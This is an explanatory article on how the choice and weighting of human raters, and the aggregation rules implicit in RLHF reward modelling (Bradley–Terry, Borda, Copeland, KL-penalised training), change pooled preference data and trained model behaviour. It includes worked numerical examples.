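# How the Choice of Raters Changes Aggregate Preference Data for AI

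## Preference data and the people who produce it

Preference data are recorded human judgements of which of two or more AI responses is better, or of how good each one is. Companies that build chatbots use these data to train their models and to compare finished models. The people who supply the judgements are raters, also called annotators or labellers, and they may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users of a product. Raters often disagree, and a developer who wants one model for everybody has to combine their answers into a single verdict. That verdict depends both on what the raters think and on the developer's choice of whom to ask and how much to count each answer.

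Disagreement among raters is hard to avoid because many requests to a chatbot have no correct answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. A reader can prefer one poem, but neither can be marked wrong the way an incorrect name for the president of the United States could be. Even when a question is factual, a rater's choice shows only that she preferred one response to the other, and both may be correct or both wrong.

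### Collecting a judgement

In the usual set-up, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's reply. A standard reward model is trained on the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, but not the rater's reason, which may have been the name, the caution or the fuller sentence.

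Developers ask for comparisons because, as Liu and his co-authors point out, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The setting varies. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, a labeller held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. ChatGPT has sometimes shown its users two replies and asked which they preferred. Visitors to Arena, a public website, compare answers from anonymous models and may declare a tie. The raters can therefore be anyone from contracted workers to whoever is using a product that day.

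These interfaces also differ in how much they record. An ordinal preference is only which option a person finds better, while a cardinal preference includes by how much. A plain choice between two responses is ordinal, whereas a score from 1 to 5 for each response, or a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", is meant to capture strength as well. Developers discard much of that information before training. Anthropic's early raters answered on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert the reward model received only the direction of each answer, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Developers who collect separate scores often pair the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one and keep only the order.

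### From judgements to a trained model

A language model is first trained to continue text. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, at this stage, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example questions with good answers until it replies like an assistant.

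Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

1. Raters rank different possible outputs of the model by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm.
2. Where several raters have judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements.
3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, which can give any response a numerical score.
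4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that responses with high scores become more likely.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for later work. It used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

Developers have to choose how to combine raters' answers. Suppose ten raters compare responses A and B, and seven prefer A. The developer can record only that A won, which omits the three who disagreed, or can record the share who preferred A, 0.7. Coyne notes that recording a simple win suits cases where disagreement is error, and that the share is better when the developer wants to know the spread of opinion. When only one rater has judged each pair, the combining happens later, when the developer fits one reward model to everybody's answers. Majority voting and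 fitting a reward model are both aggregation rules, meaning procedures that turn many people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. For each recorded comparison, training scores both responses, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score of the response the rater chose relative to the one the rater rejected. The adjustment is large when the model had scored the rejected response higher, and small when it had already scored the chosen response much higher. The Bradley–Terry model links the gap between two scores to the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen. In its standard form, the score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response but not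 on who the rater is, so raters with opposite preferences about the same pair of responses push the same two scores in opposite directions.

The language model then trains against that number. It generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left to itself this process tends to go wrong, since the reward model is only an approximation and the language model can drift towards odd responses that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The quantity they maximise is

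average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is a response from the model in training (π), and π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the old ones. A large β keeps the two models close together, and a small β lets the score dominate. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the recorded pairs.

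### Where human judgements still matter in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and the model trains on the result without a human rater. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, but it doesn't apply to questions such as which of two poems is better.

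A developer can use another AI model to compare responses to open-ended requests. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI judgements have low noise and high bias. Human data can still be biased, though, because collecting more judgements from the same kind of rater averages out their random errors but not a taste that all of them share.

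Another approach uses written rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A model usually does the grading. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its items include naming exactly five artefacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference judgements as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where no automatic check exists.

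It is hard to tell how much work human raters still do. According to Lambert, academic experiments find that AI-made preference data perform about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Some of the research he cites gets its best results when people judge the hard cases and a model judges the rest. The mix of human and AI data behind the latest commercial models is not public, so his account of industry practice rests on his experience as a practitioner, not on measurement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

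People's judgements also serve purposes other than training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points to their use in safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful text), in benchmarks, and in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad outputs. Replacing human raters does not remove the question of whose views count. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, a model compares responses against written principles, but somebody has to write those principles. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* argues that some objections to RLHF also apply to this method.

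### Who answers, how much they count, and what they think

Suppose a company collects comparisons of the same two responses in March and June, and the share of judgements favouring response A falls from 65 to 35 per cent. Different people may have answered in June, the company may have weighted the same people's answers differently, or the raters may have changed their minds. We cannot tell from the two percentages alone which of these happened.

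A little notation keeps them apart. Sort the raters into kinds, by age or country or anything else that matters. Let w₁ be the share of the total weight that falls on raters of kind 1, and p₁ the share of their judgements that favour A, and so on for the other kinds. The pooled share in favour of A is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose there are two kinds of rater, and A wins 80 per cent of the judgements from kind 1 and 20 per cent of those from kind 2. If kind 1 has three quarters of the weight, then P = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If it has only a quarter, P = 0.35. Recruiting different people, or counting the same people differently, changes the weights (the w's), whereas the rates at which each kind prefers A (the p's) change when raters change their minds. Raters do change their minds, sometimes within one long labelling session, but measuring how the choice of raters affects pooled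 data requires holding the p's fixed and varying the w's.

Rater composition is the share of judgements that comes from each kind of rater. Because it counts judgements rather than people, a worker who labels 500 pairs contributes ten times as much as one who labels 50. Composition can change the overall result even when nobody changes their opinion, just as attendance can change the result of a vote. For example, a block of flats might vote on whether quiet hours should begin at nine in the evening, which all the retired residents want and all the working residents oppose. At a meeting on a Tuesday afternoon, 12 retired and 6 working residents attend, and the proposal passes by 12 votes to 6. At a meeting on a Tuesday evening, the same 12 retired residents attend along with 20 working ones, and it fails by 20 votes to 12.

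Wealth distribution means how much each of the people whose preferences are pooled owns. It can change a group's decision even if the same people take part. Suppose a street of six households agrees to build whichever project raises more money in pledges. Four households want a playground and have savings of 10,000 each. Two want a greenhouse and have 40,000 each. Every household pledges 1 per cent of its savings to its favourite. The playground raises 400 and the greenhouse 800, so the street builds a greenhouse. If the same total were spread evenly, each household would have 20,000, and the playground would raise 800 and the greenhouse 400. No household would have changed its favourite or the fraction of its savings it was willing to give. A show of hands would have favoured the playground by four to two in both cases, so wealth mattered because the street counted money. Raters do not bid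 for the responses they prefer, so any influence of wealth on preference data must be less direct.

Whether a different mix of raters makes the data worse or merely different depends on what the judgements are for. Coyne argues that developers rarely make this explicit, and he distinguishes three possible roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. The best raters for this role are those who imitate the designers most closely, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the second, evidence, raters help to establish a fact. A developer who wants to know whether a medical claim is true should look for expertise, while one who wants to know what a community finds offensive needs a sample that resembles the community. In the third, authority, raters have standing to decide how the system behaves, as a jury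 or a small legislature would. Coyne thinks they can have this standing only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. An unrepresentative pool is therefore not a defect under extension, but it makes an estimate of community opinion unreliable, and under authority it removes the raters' claim to decide.

Social choice theory is the general study of aggregation rules. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes social welfare functions, which turn individual rankings of the options into a group ranking, from social choice functions, which return a single winner. In an election under plurality voting, for example, each voter names one favourite, and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns more points the higher it is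 ranked on each ballot. Both rules use only ordinal preferences. A theorist can study how changing the ballots affects the outcome under a fixed rule, or compare different rules on the same ballots. The same can be done with preference data, treating responses as candidates and raters as voters. The main difference is that developers choose their raters, while the law determines who can vote in a political election.

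## How pooled comparisons become a single score

When a developer fits a reward model to pooled comparisons of only two responses, the response with the higher pooled win rate, meaning the share of all judgements on the pair that it wins, gets the higher score. With three or more responses, the scores rank them by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the alternatives. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that training can amount to a Borda count even when the designers intend to stay neutral about how preferences are aggregated.

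### The Bradley–Terry formula

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

To fit the model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That probability, the likelihood, is the product of σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over every comparison in the data. Sums are easier to work with than long products, so in practice the developer minimises the negative logarithm:

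loss = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The formula makes sense if all raters share one underlying ranking and sometimes make mistakes, more often when two responses are close in quality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under this assumption, raters are interchangeable and their conflicting answers are noise around a common truth. When raters want different things, the formula still produces one set of scores for all of them.

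*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model. In its example, the developer of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else. The reward model has no record of anyone's income, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less to all students.

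### Two groups and one pair of responses

Suppose raters make n judgements on A and B, and k of them favour A. Writing d for the gap r(A) − r(B), the loss is

−k log σ(d) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(d))

and its slope with respect to d is nσ(d) − k. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is at σ(d) = k/n. The fitted model therefore predicts exactly the pooled win rate P = k/n, and the gap between the scores is

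d = ln(P / (1 − P))

Now suppose the raters come from two groups. Group 1 prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time, and group 2 prefers A 30 per cent of the time. If group 1 supplies 40 per cent of the judgements, A's pooled win rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, and A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.160. If group 1 supplies only 30 per cent, A's pooled win rate is 0.48, and B's score is higher by 0.080. The scores are equal when group 1 supplies one third of the judgements, because A's pooled win rate is then one half.

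In both cases the gap is small, although each group has a clear preference. A developer who sees only the pooled rate can't tell whether two groups disagree sharply or the raters hardly care either way.

### How training sharpens a small gap

A score gap as small as 0.160 can lead to a large difference in behaviour once the language model trains against the scores. The objective given earlier subtracts the penalty coefficient β from the score for each unit of KL divergence from the starting model. With β = 0.1, each unit subtracts only 0.1 points, so the model can move far from its starting point for a modest gain in score.

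Halpern and colleagues give the exact solution, on the assumption that training finds the best possible probabilities for each prompt. (They write β for the inverse of the coefficient, so 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.) Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). For two responses this means

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

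If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the old odds are 1. The gap is the logarithm of the pooled odds, so the new odds are the pooled odds raised to the power 1/β, here 10. Odds of 54 to 46 become about 5 to 1, and the trained model gives A 83 per cent of the time. With group 1 at 30 per cent, odds of 48 to 52 become about 0.45 to 1, and it gives A 31 per cent of the time.

| KL penalty coefficient | How often the model gives A, group 1 at 40% | How often the model gives A, group 1 at 30% |
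|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 17% |

The same ten-point change in rater composition moves the model's behaviour by 6 points when the coefficient is 1 and by 52 points when it is 0.1. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave A 20 per cent of the time, training with a coefficient of 0.1 would raise A to 55 per cent when group 1 supplies 40 per cent of the judgements, and lower it to 10 per cent when group 1 supplies 30 per cent. Real training will not produce exactly these figures, because a language model shares its parameters across prompts and developers may stop before the optimum, but the direction of the effect is general. Halpern and colleagues warn that optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the scores.

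### Why the scores follow the Borda order

The fitted scores reproduce the pooled win rate when there are two responses, but an exact fit may be impossible with three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the judgements. Pooling can produce such a cycle even when every rater has a consistent ranking. To fit it exactly, the score r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A), each by ln 2. No three numbers satisfy all of these conditions, so the fitted scores can only approximate the pooled win rates.

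The compromise takes a definite form if we assume that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, that there are enough judgements to reveal the true pooled win rates, and that each response can take any score. The reasoning below closely follows a short proof by Halpern and colleagues.

1. Raising the score of a response y affects every comparison that includes y. Against an opponent z, it changes the loss at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one.
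2. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero across y's opponents. The average win rate that the model predicts for y therefore equals y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predictions for individual pairs may still be wrong.
3. Suppose y has a higher score than y′. The model then predicts that y does better than y′ against every other response, and that y beats y′ more than half the time. So y has the higher predicted average.
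4. By step 2, y also has the higher Borda score. The scores and the Borda scores put the responses in the same order.

In the cycle of A, B and C, every response has a Borda score of one half, so the model gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on pairs where two thirds of the judgements went one way.

The balancing equation in step 2 is much older than chatbots, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry found it independently, as did Ford, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Anderson and co-authors stated the result in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues then proved it for RLHF with hidden context, including raters who disagree.

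Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a simulation. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. From 0.8 upwards, its value was twice its number in half of the judgements and zero in the other half, so the average value kept rising up to 1. The Borda score rose to 0.9 just below the cut-off and then dropped to 0.45, because options above the cut-off came last in half of the judgements. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely matched the Borda scores and differed from the average values.

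### Where majority voting and Borda disagree

Suppose a share p of the raters ranks A over B over C, and everyone else ranks B over C over A. A beats B with a share p of the judgements and beats C with the same share, while B beats C unanimously. The Borda scores are

- A: (p + p) / 2 = p
- B: ((1 − p) + 1) / 2 = 1 − p/2
- C: ((1 − p) + 0) / 2 = (1 − p)/2

A majority vote ranks A above B when p exceeds 1/2, but Borda does so only when p exceeds 2/3. The aggregation rule therefore determines which shifts in rater composition change the winner. If p falls from 0.70 to 0.60, A loses first place under Borda but not under majority voting. If p falls from 0.55 to 0.45, only the majority winner changes, because B already leads under Borda.

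*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Three of them (p = 0.6) rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Red collects 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to such comparisons, would lean towards red even though most of the people put blue first.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted from the scores |
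|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

Blue's average is 60 per cent in both columns, as step 2 requires, and the averages for red and green also match. But the scores give the wrong percentage for every pair and reverse the majority between blue and red. Red scores 0.31 higher than blue. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, it would answer "red" about 95 per cent of the time after training.

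People disagree about whether this is a fault. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* calls the result counterintuitive and unlikely to reflect what the group wants. In the result's favour, everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda rewards broad acceptability, but also report the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

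Borda also lets raters gain by misreporting their preferences, a weakness Siththaranjan and colleagues take from the voting literature. If the three people who prefer blue falsely claimed to prefer green to red, red's Borda score would drop from 0.7 to 0.4, and blue would win with 0.6.

The result also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of C, and raters treat it exactly like C. B now has two unanimous wins instead of one, and A needs three quarters of the raters to overtake it. With k versions of C, the share A needs is (k + 1)/(k + 2), which approaches unanimity as k grows. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a practical concern, because a language model that writes many answers to one prompt will often give the same answer in different words.

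### When the Borda result holds

The equivalence with Borda depends on how developers collect and record the comparisons. If some responses appear as opponents more often than others, they count more in the average, and a response's score can rise or fall depending on which opponents it was compared with.

In practice, a reward model also can't score each response independently, because it uses the same parameters to score all of them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model cannot in general reproduce the Borda ranking. Such a model can even rank one response below another when every rater prefers the first.

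According to Halpern and colleagues, if the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair, fitting Bradley–Terry scores ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none. Blue therefore comes first because the developer recorded the answers differently, even though the people and their opinions are the same.

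It may also matter whether each comparison has only one label. Dong and colleagues report a result by Xiao and co-authors (2025) that RLHF is consistent with majority rule in this case. A response that beats every other by majority comes first, and if the majority preferences across all pairs form a ranking, the scores follow it. This is compatible with the Borda theorem because, with one label per pair, every recorded win rate is either 0 or 1, so ranking by average win rate is the same as ranking by the number of comparisons won.

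A single person then decides each contest, so the outcome depends on who that person is. Suppose the developer draws one of the five people at random, separately for each pair of colours. Blue wins both of its contests 36 per cent of the time, and red wins both of its contests 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle and the three colours tie. Agreement with the recorded labels therefore does not guarantee agreement with the majority of the group from which the developer drew the raters. The composition of that group still affects the result, because it changes the odds of each label.

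Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment on language-model reward models that gives some idea of what happens when these conditions hold only roughly. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4 per cent of cases, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. Changing the mix of judgements changed the scores, but the mix here came from the instructions to raters, and many aggregation rules other than Borda could also produce a result in between.

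### Pooled training as a random choice of rater

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026) study anonymous RLHF, where the developer trains on everybody's comparisons and ignores who made them. They prove that the resulting model serves each person, on average, exactly as well as a procedure that draws one labeller at random for each query and gives the answer she chooses. Each labeller's chance of being drawn is her share of the training labels on that query.

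In this set-up, a query is a choice between two options. The theorem assumes linear utilities, meaning that each person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, and people differ only in their weights. The model has its own weights and picks an option with the Bradley–Terry probability. A person's benefit is her average utility from the model's choices over all queries, compared with what a coin flip would give her. The theorem also requires the same queries to appear in the same proportions in use as in training.

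The proof uses the same kind of balancing as the Borda result. At the best fit, the model's choice probabilities differ from the labellers' choice frequencies on many queries, but these errors average to zero across queries when each is multiplied by the difference in features between the two options. Utilities are linear in those features, so the errors also cancel in each person's average utility.

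In the colour example, suppose users ask equally often for a choice between blue and red, blue and green, and red and green. A model that follows the predicted win rates in the table answers "blue" to 40 per cent of all queries, "red" to 47 per cent and "green" to 13 per cent. Asking a randomly drawn person each time gives the same overall percentages, but the results can differ considerably on individual queries. When the choice is between blue and red, the model picks blue 42 per cent of the time, while a random person picks it 60 per cent of the time.

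If a group supplies 30 per cent of the labels on every query, then on average the model serves people as if that group decided 30 per cent of the answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that developers already set everyone's weight this way when they choose who enters the labelling pool. Using the preferences of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, and reducing each response to 15 features, they found that pooled training left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would. They also show how to limit this loss. The theorem applies exactly only if the features capture everything people care about and stay fixed during training, and they acknowledge that real alignment training may meet neither condition.

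The penalty coefficient explains why this result seems to clash with the two-group example, in which a randomly drawn judgement favours A 54 per cent of the time but the trained model gives A 83 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the deployed model answers with the fitted Bradley–Terry probability, which is what a coefficient of 1 produces if the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. The example uses a coefficient of 0.1, which multiplies every gap between scores by ten. Within their own framework, they show that scaling up the model's weights makes its choices increasingly deterministic, until it always picks the higher-scoring option.

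Without sharpening, pooled training works like a lottery among raters, in which a group's influence is proportional to its share of the judgements. Strong sharpening makes it more like a winner-take-all vote, so changing the mix of raters has little effect when one response is well ahead and a very large effect when the scores are nearly level.

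## How large a change in raters is needed to reverse a result

### The threshold for one pair

In the earlier two-group example, group 1 supplied 40 per cent of the judgements and preferred response A 90 per cent of the time, while group 2 preferred A 30 per cent of the time, so A won 54 per cent overall. Because the groups' preferences differ by 60 points, each percentage point of the judgements that the developer moves from group 1 to group 2 lowers A's pooled win rate by 0.6 points. A is 4 points above 50 per cent, so B wins once group 1's share falls by more than about 6.7 points (4 / 0.6), to below one third.

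The same reasoning works for any two groups:

share that must move = (P − 0.5) / (p₁ − p₂)

Here P is A's pooled win rate, p₁ is its win rate in the group that loses share, and p₂ is its win rate in the group that gains share. The table gives the change in share needed to reverse the result, in percentage points of all judgements.

| A's lead over 50% | Groups 10 points apart | Groups 30 points apart | Groups 60 points apart |
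|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 points | 40 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 points | no reversal possible | 33.3 | 16.7 |

Composition therefore matters most when the margin is small or the groups are far apart. A reversal also requires group 1 to supply enough of the original judgements, since its share can't fall below zero, and it does so only if group 2 prefers B. The pooled win rate is a weighted average of the groups' win rates, so if A wins more than half the judgements in every group, no mix of those groups can make B win the direct comparison. In the bottom-left cell, a pooled rate of 60 per cent and a gap of 10 points mean that A wins at least half the judgements in both groups.

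This protection covers only the groups whose win rates the developer has measured. Suppose A wins among both young and old raters in one country. If the developer then recruits in another country, young raters there may disagree with young raters in the first country, and the win rates used in the formula may no longer be right for the two age groups.

The number of judgements needed to reverse a result also depends on how the mix changes. With 1,000 judgements in the original example, the developer can produce a tie between A and B by replacing 67 judgements from group 1 with judgements from group 2, by deleting 100 from group 1, or by adding 200 from group 2. Replacement needs the fewest because each swap removes a likely vote for A and adds a likely vote for B.

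A large sample doesn't make a result less sensitive to the mix of raters. The standard error of a 54 per cent win rate in 1,000 independent judgements is about 1.6 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100,000 judgements from the same mix of raters, the lead would be nearly certain, but a shift of 6.7 points in that mix would still erase it.

With three or more responses, the fitted scores follow the Borda order, and the formula uses differences in Borda score instead of win rates. In an earlier example, some raters ranked A over B over C and the rest ranked B over C over A. A's Borda score is 0.5 above B's among the A-first raters and 1 below B's among the others, a gap of 1.5. If 70 per cent of raters put A first, A's pooled lead is 0.05. A's lead therefore disappears when the share of A-first raters falls by 0.05 / 1.5, or 3.3 percentage points, to the two-thirds threshold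 found earlier.

### When different people rate each response

In a direct comparison, each rater sees both responses, so A wins if every rater prefers it. If raters instead score one response at a time, different people may score A and B, and B can then score higher overall even if every rater prefers A.

Suppose strict raters give A a 3 and B a 2, while lenient raters give A a 5 and B a 4. Everyone thinks A is better by one point. But strict raters supply 80 per cent of the ratings for A, and lenient raters supply 80 per cent of the ratings for B. The averages are

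- A: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4
- B: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6

B comes out ahead. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. Lenient raters score everything 2 points higher, and B has 60 points more of them than A has, which adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to B's average relative to A's. A's real advantage is only 1. In general the order reverses when

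difference in the lenient share × difference in leniency > difference in quality

If A were better by only 0.1, a difference of just over 5 points in the lenient share would be enough to reverse the result. A difference that size can easily arise by accident, for example when a company has workers rate one version of its model in March and a new batch of workers rate the next version in June.

Pairwise comparisons are not completely safe either, because many pairs never meet directly. Suppose raters compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B. Two groups judge these pairs in different proportions:

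| | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A wins 19 of 20 (95%) | B wins 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Group 2 | A wins 48 of 80 (60%) | B wins 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Both groups | A wins 67 of 100 | B wins 83 of 100 |

A Bradley–Terry model ranks A over B over C when fitted to either group alone, but B over A over C when fitted to all 200 judgements. The order changes because group 2 likes C more than group 1 does, and group 2 judged most of the comparisons between A and C.

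### Merging groups that agree

The property that fails here is called consistency in social choice theory. A rule is consistent if, whenever two separate groups of voters reach the same result, merging them gives that result too. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) describe consistency as the essential property of scoring functions, which award points for each position on a ballot. The Borda count is a scoring function. A response's Borda points in the merged group are the sum of its points in the two separate groups, so if A has more points than B in both, it has more in total.

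For pooled comparisons, that argument requires each group to judge every pair equally often, which neither group did in the table above. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that the Bradley–Terry model and its relatives violate some consistency conditions and don't always follow the majority. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, these findings depend heavily on some pairs receiving more comparisons than others.

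Consistency is also different from following the majority. Scoring functions are consistent, but they can reject a response that beats every other one head to head, as Borda did in the colour example. The Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins, never rejects such a response but isn't consistent. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* gives an example with seven candidates in which groups of five and three voters produce the same Copeland ranking, with candidate a first and b second. When the groups merge, b has six wins and a has five, so b comes first. Young and Levenglick proved that a rule can have both properties, and that Kemeny's rule is the only one that also treats all candidates alike and respects unanimous preferences. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with voters' pairwise choices.

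### When a reward model overrules everyone

So far each response could take any score. Agreement can also fail, as mentioned earlier, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves this with a theorem about two conditions:

- Unanimity (Pareto optimality): if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher.
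- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority choices on all pairs form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the model produces it.

The theorem covers training methods that add up a penalty for every judgement the scores contradict, with larger penalties for larger contradictions. If the penalty function is convex and never decreases, or is strictly convex, the method violates both conditions for some sets of raters. The theorem excludes functions with their minimum at zero, because they would let a model that scores everything equally count as a perfect fit. It applies to the Bradley–Terry loss and hinge loss, both common choices.

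The proof uses an example with six responses. The version below has specific numbers and everyday names for the features, with length and politeness measured relative to response c.

| Response | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Sixty per cent of the raters like long answers and care three times as much about politeness as about length. They rank the responses, from best to worst, a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other 40 per cent only want short answers, and rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Both groups prefer c′ to c, the first because it is slightly politer and the second because it is slightly shorter.

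The Bradley–Terry fit to all 15 pairs puts a weight of about 0.22 on length and 0.09 on politeness. This gives c a score of 0 and c′ a score of about −0.02, so the model ranks c above c′ even though no rater prefers c. The model's ranking also differs from the majority's, which weights of 1 on length and 3 on politeness would have reproduced exactly. The fitted weights depend mainly on the large differences between the a, b and c pairs, where the groups disagree and longer responses are usually also politer. Since c and c′ are nearly identical, ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

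Changing the mix of raters can reverse which of two items scores higher, even when all raters agree on the pair and none changes her mind. No rater prefers c to c′, but c scores higher when the group that likes politeness makes up 60 per cent of raters. If that group makes up 52 per cent instead, the weight on length falls to almost zero and c′ scores higher.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that penalising the model only for contradicting the majority on each pair restores majority consistency. It also proves that no rule using only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity when scores are linear. Kemeny's rule, when restricted to rankings that a linear score can produce, stays consistent when groups merge but can violate unanimity. Forcing it to respect unanimity makes it lose that consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026)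 reports a training method that violates the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

The theorem proves that such failures exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the features stay fixed, as they do when a developer trains only the final layer of a reward model. Developers often train the whole network, which can learn new features that separate c from c′. Noothigattu and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry fitting does satisfy unanimity when every response can take any score.

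### How few votes can change a leaderboard

Public leaderboards show how small the margins are in real data. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, ranked language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to its visitors' votes, with one score per model instead of one per response. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to delete to change which model ranked first.

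They could not try every possible set of votes, so they used an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Choose two models whose order might change, starting with those closest in score.
3. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between the two models would change without it. This estimate, called the vote's influence, comes from the slope of the fitted scores with respect to the vote's weight, so there is no need to refit the model thousands of times. Surprising results have more influence than expected ones.
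4. Sort the votes by influence and select those that do most to keep the leading model ahead.
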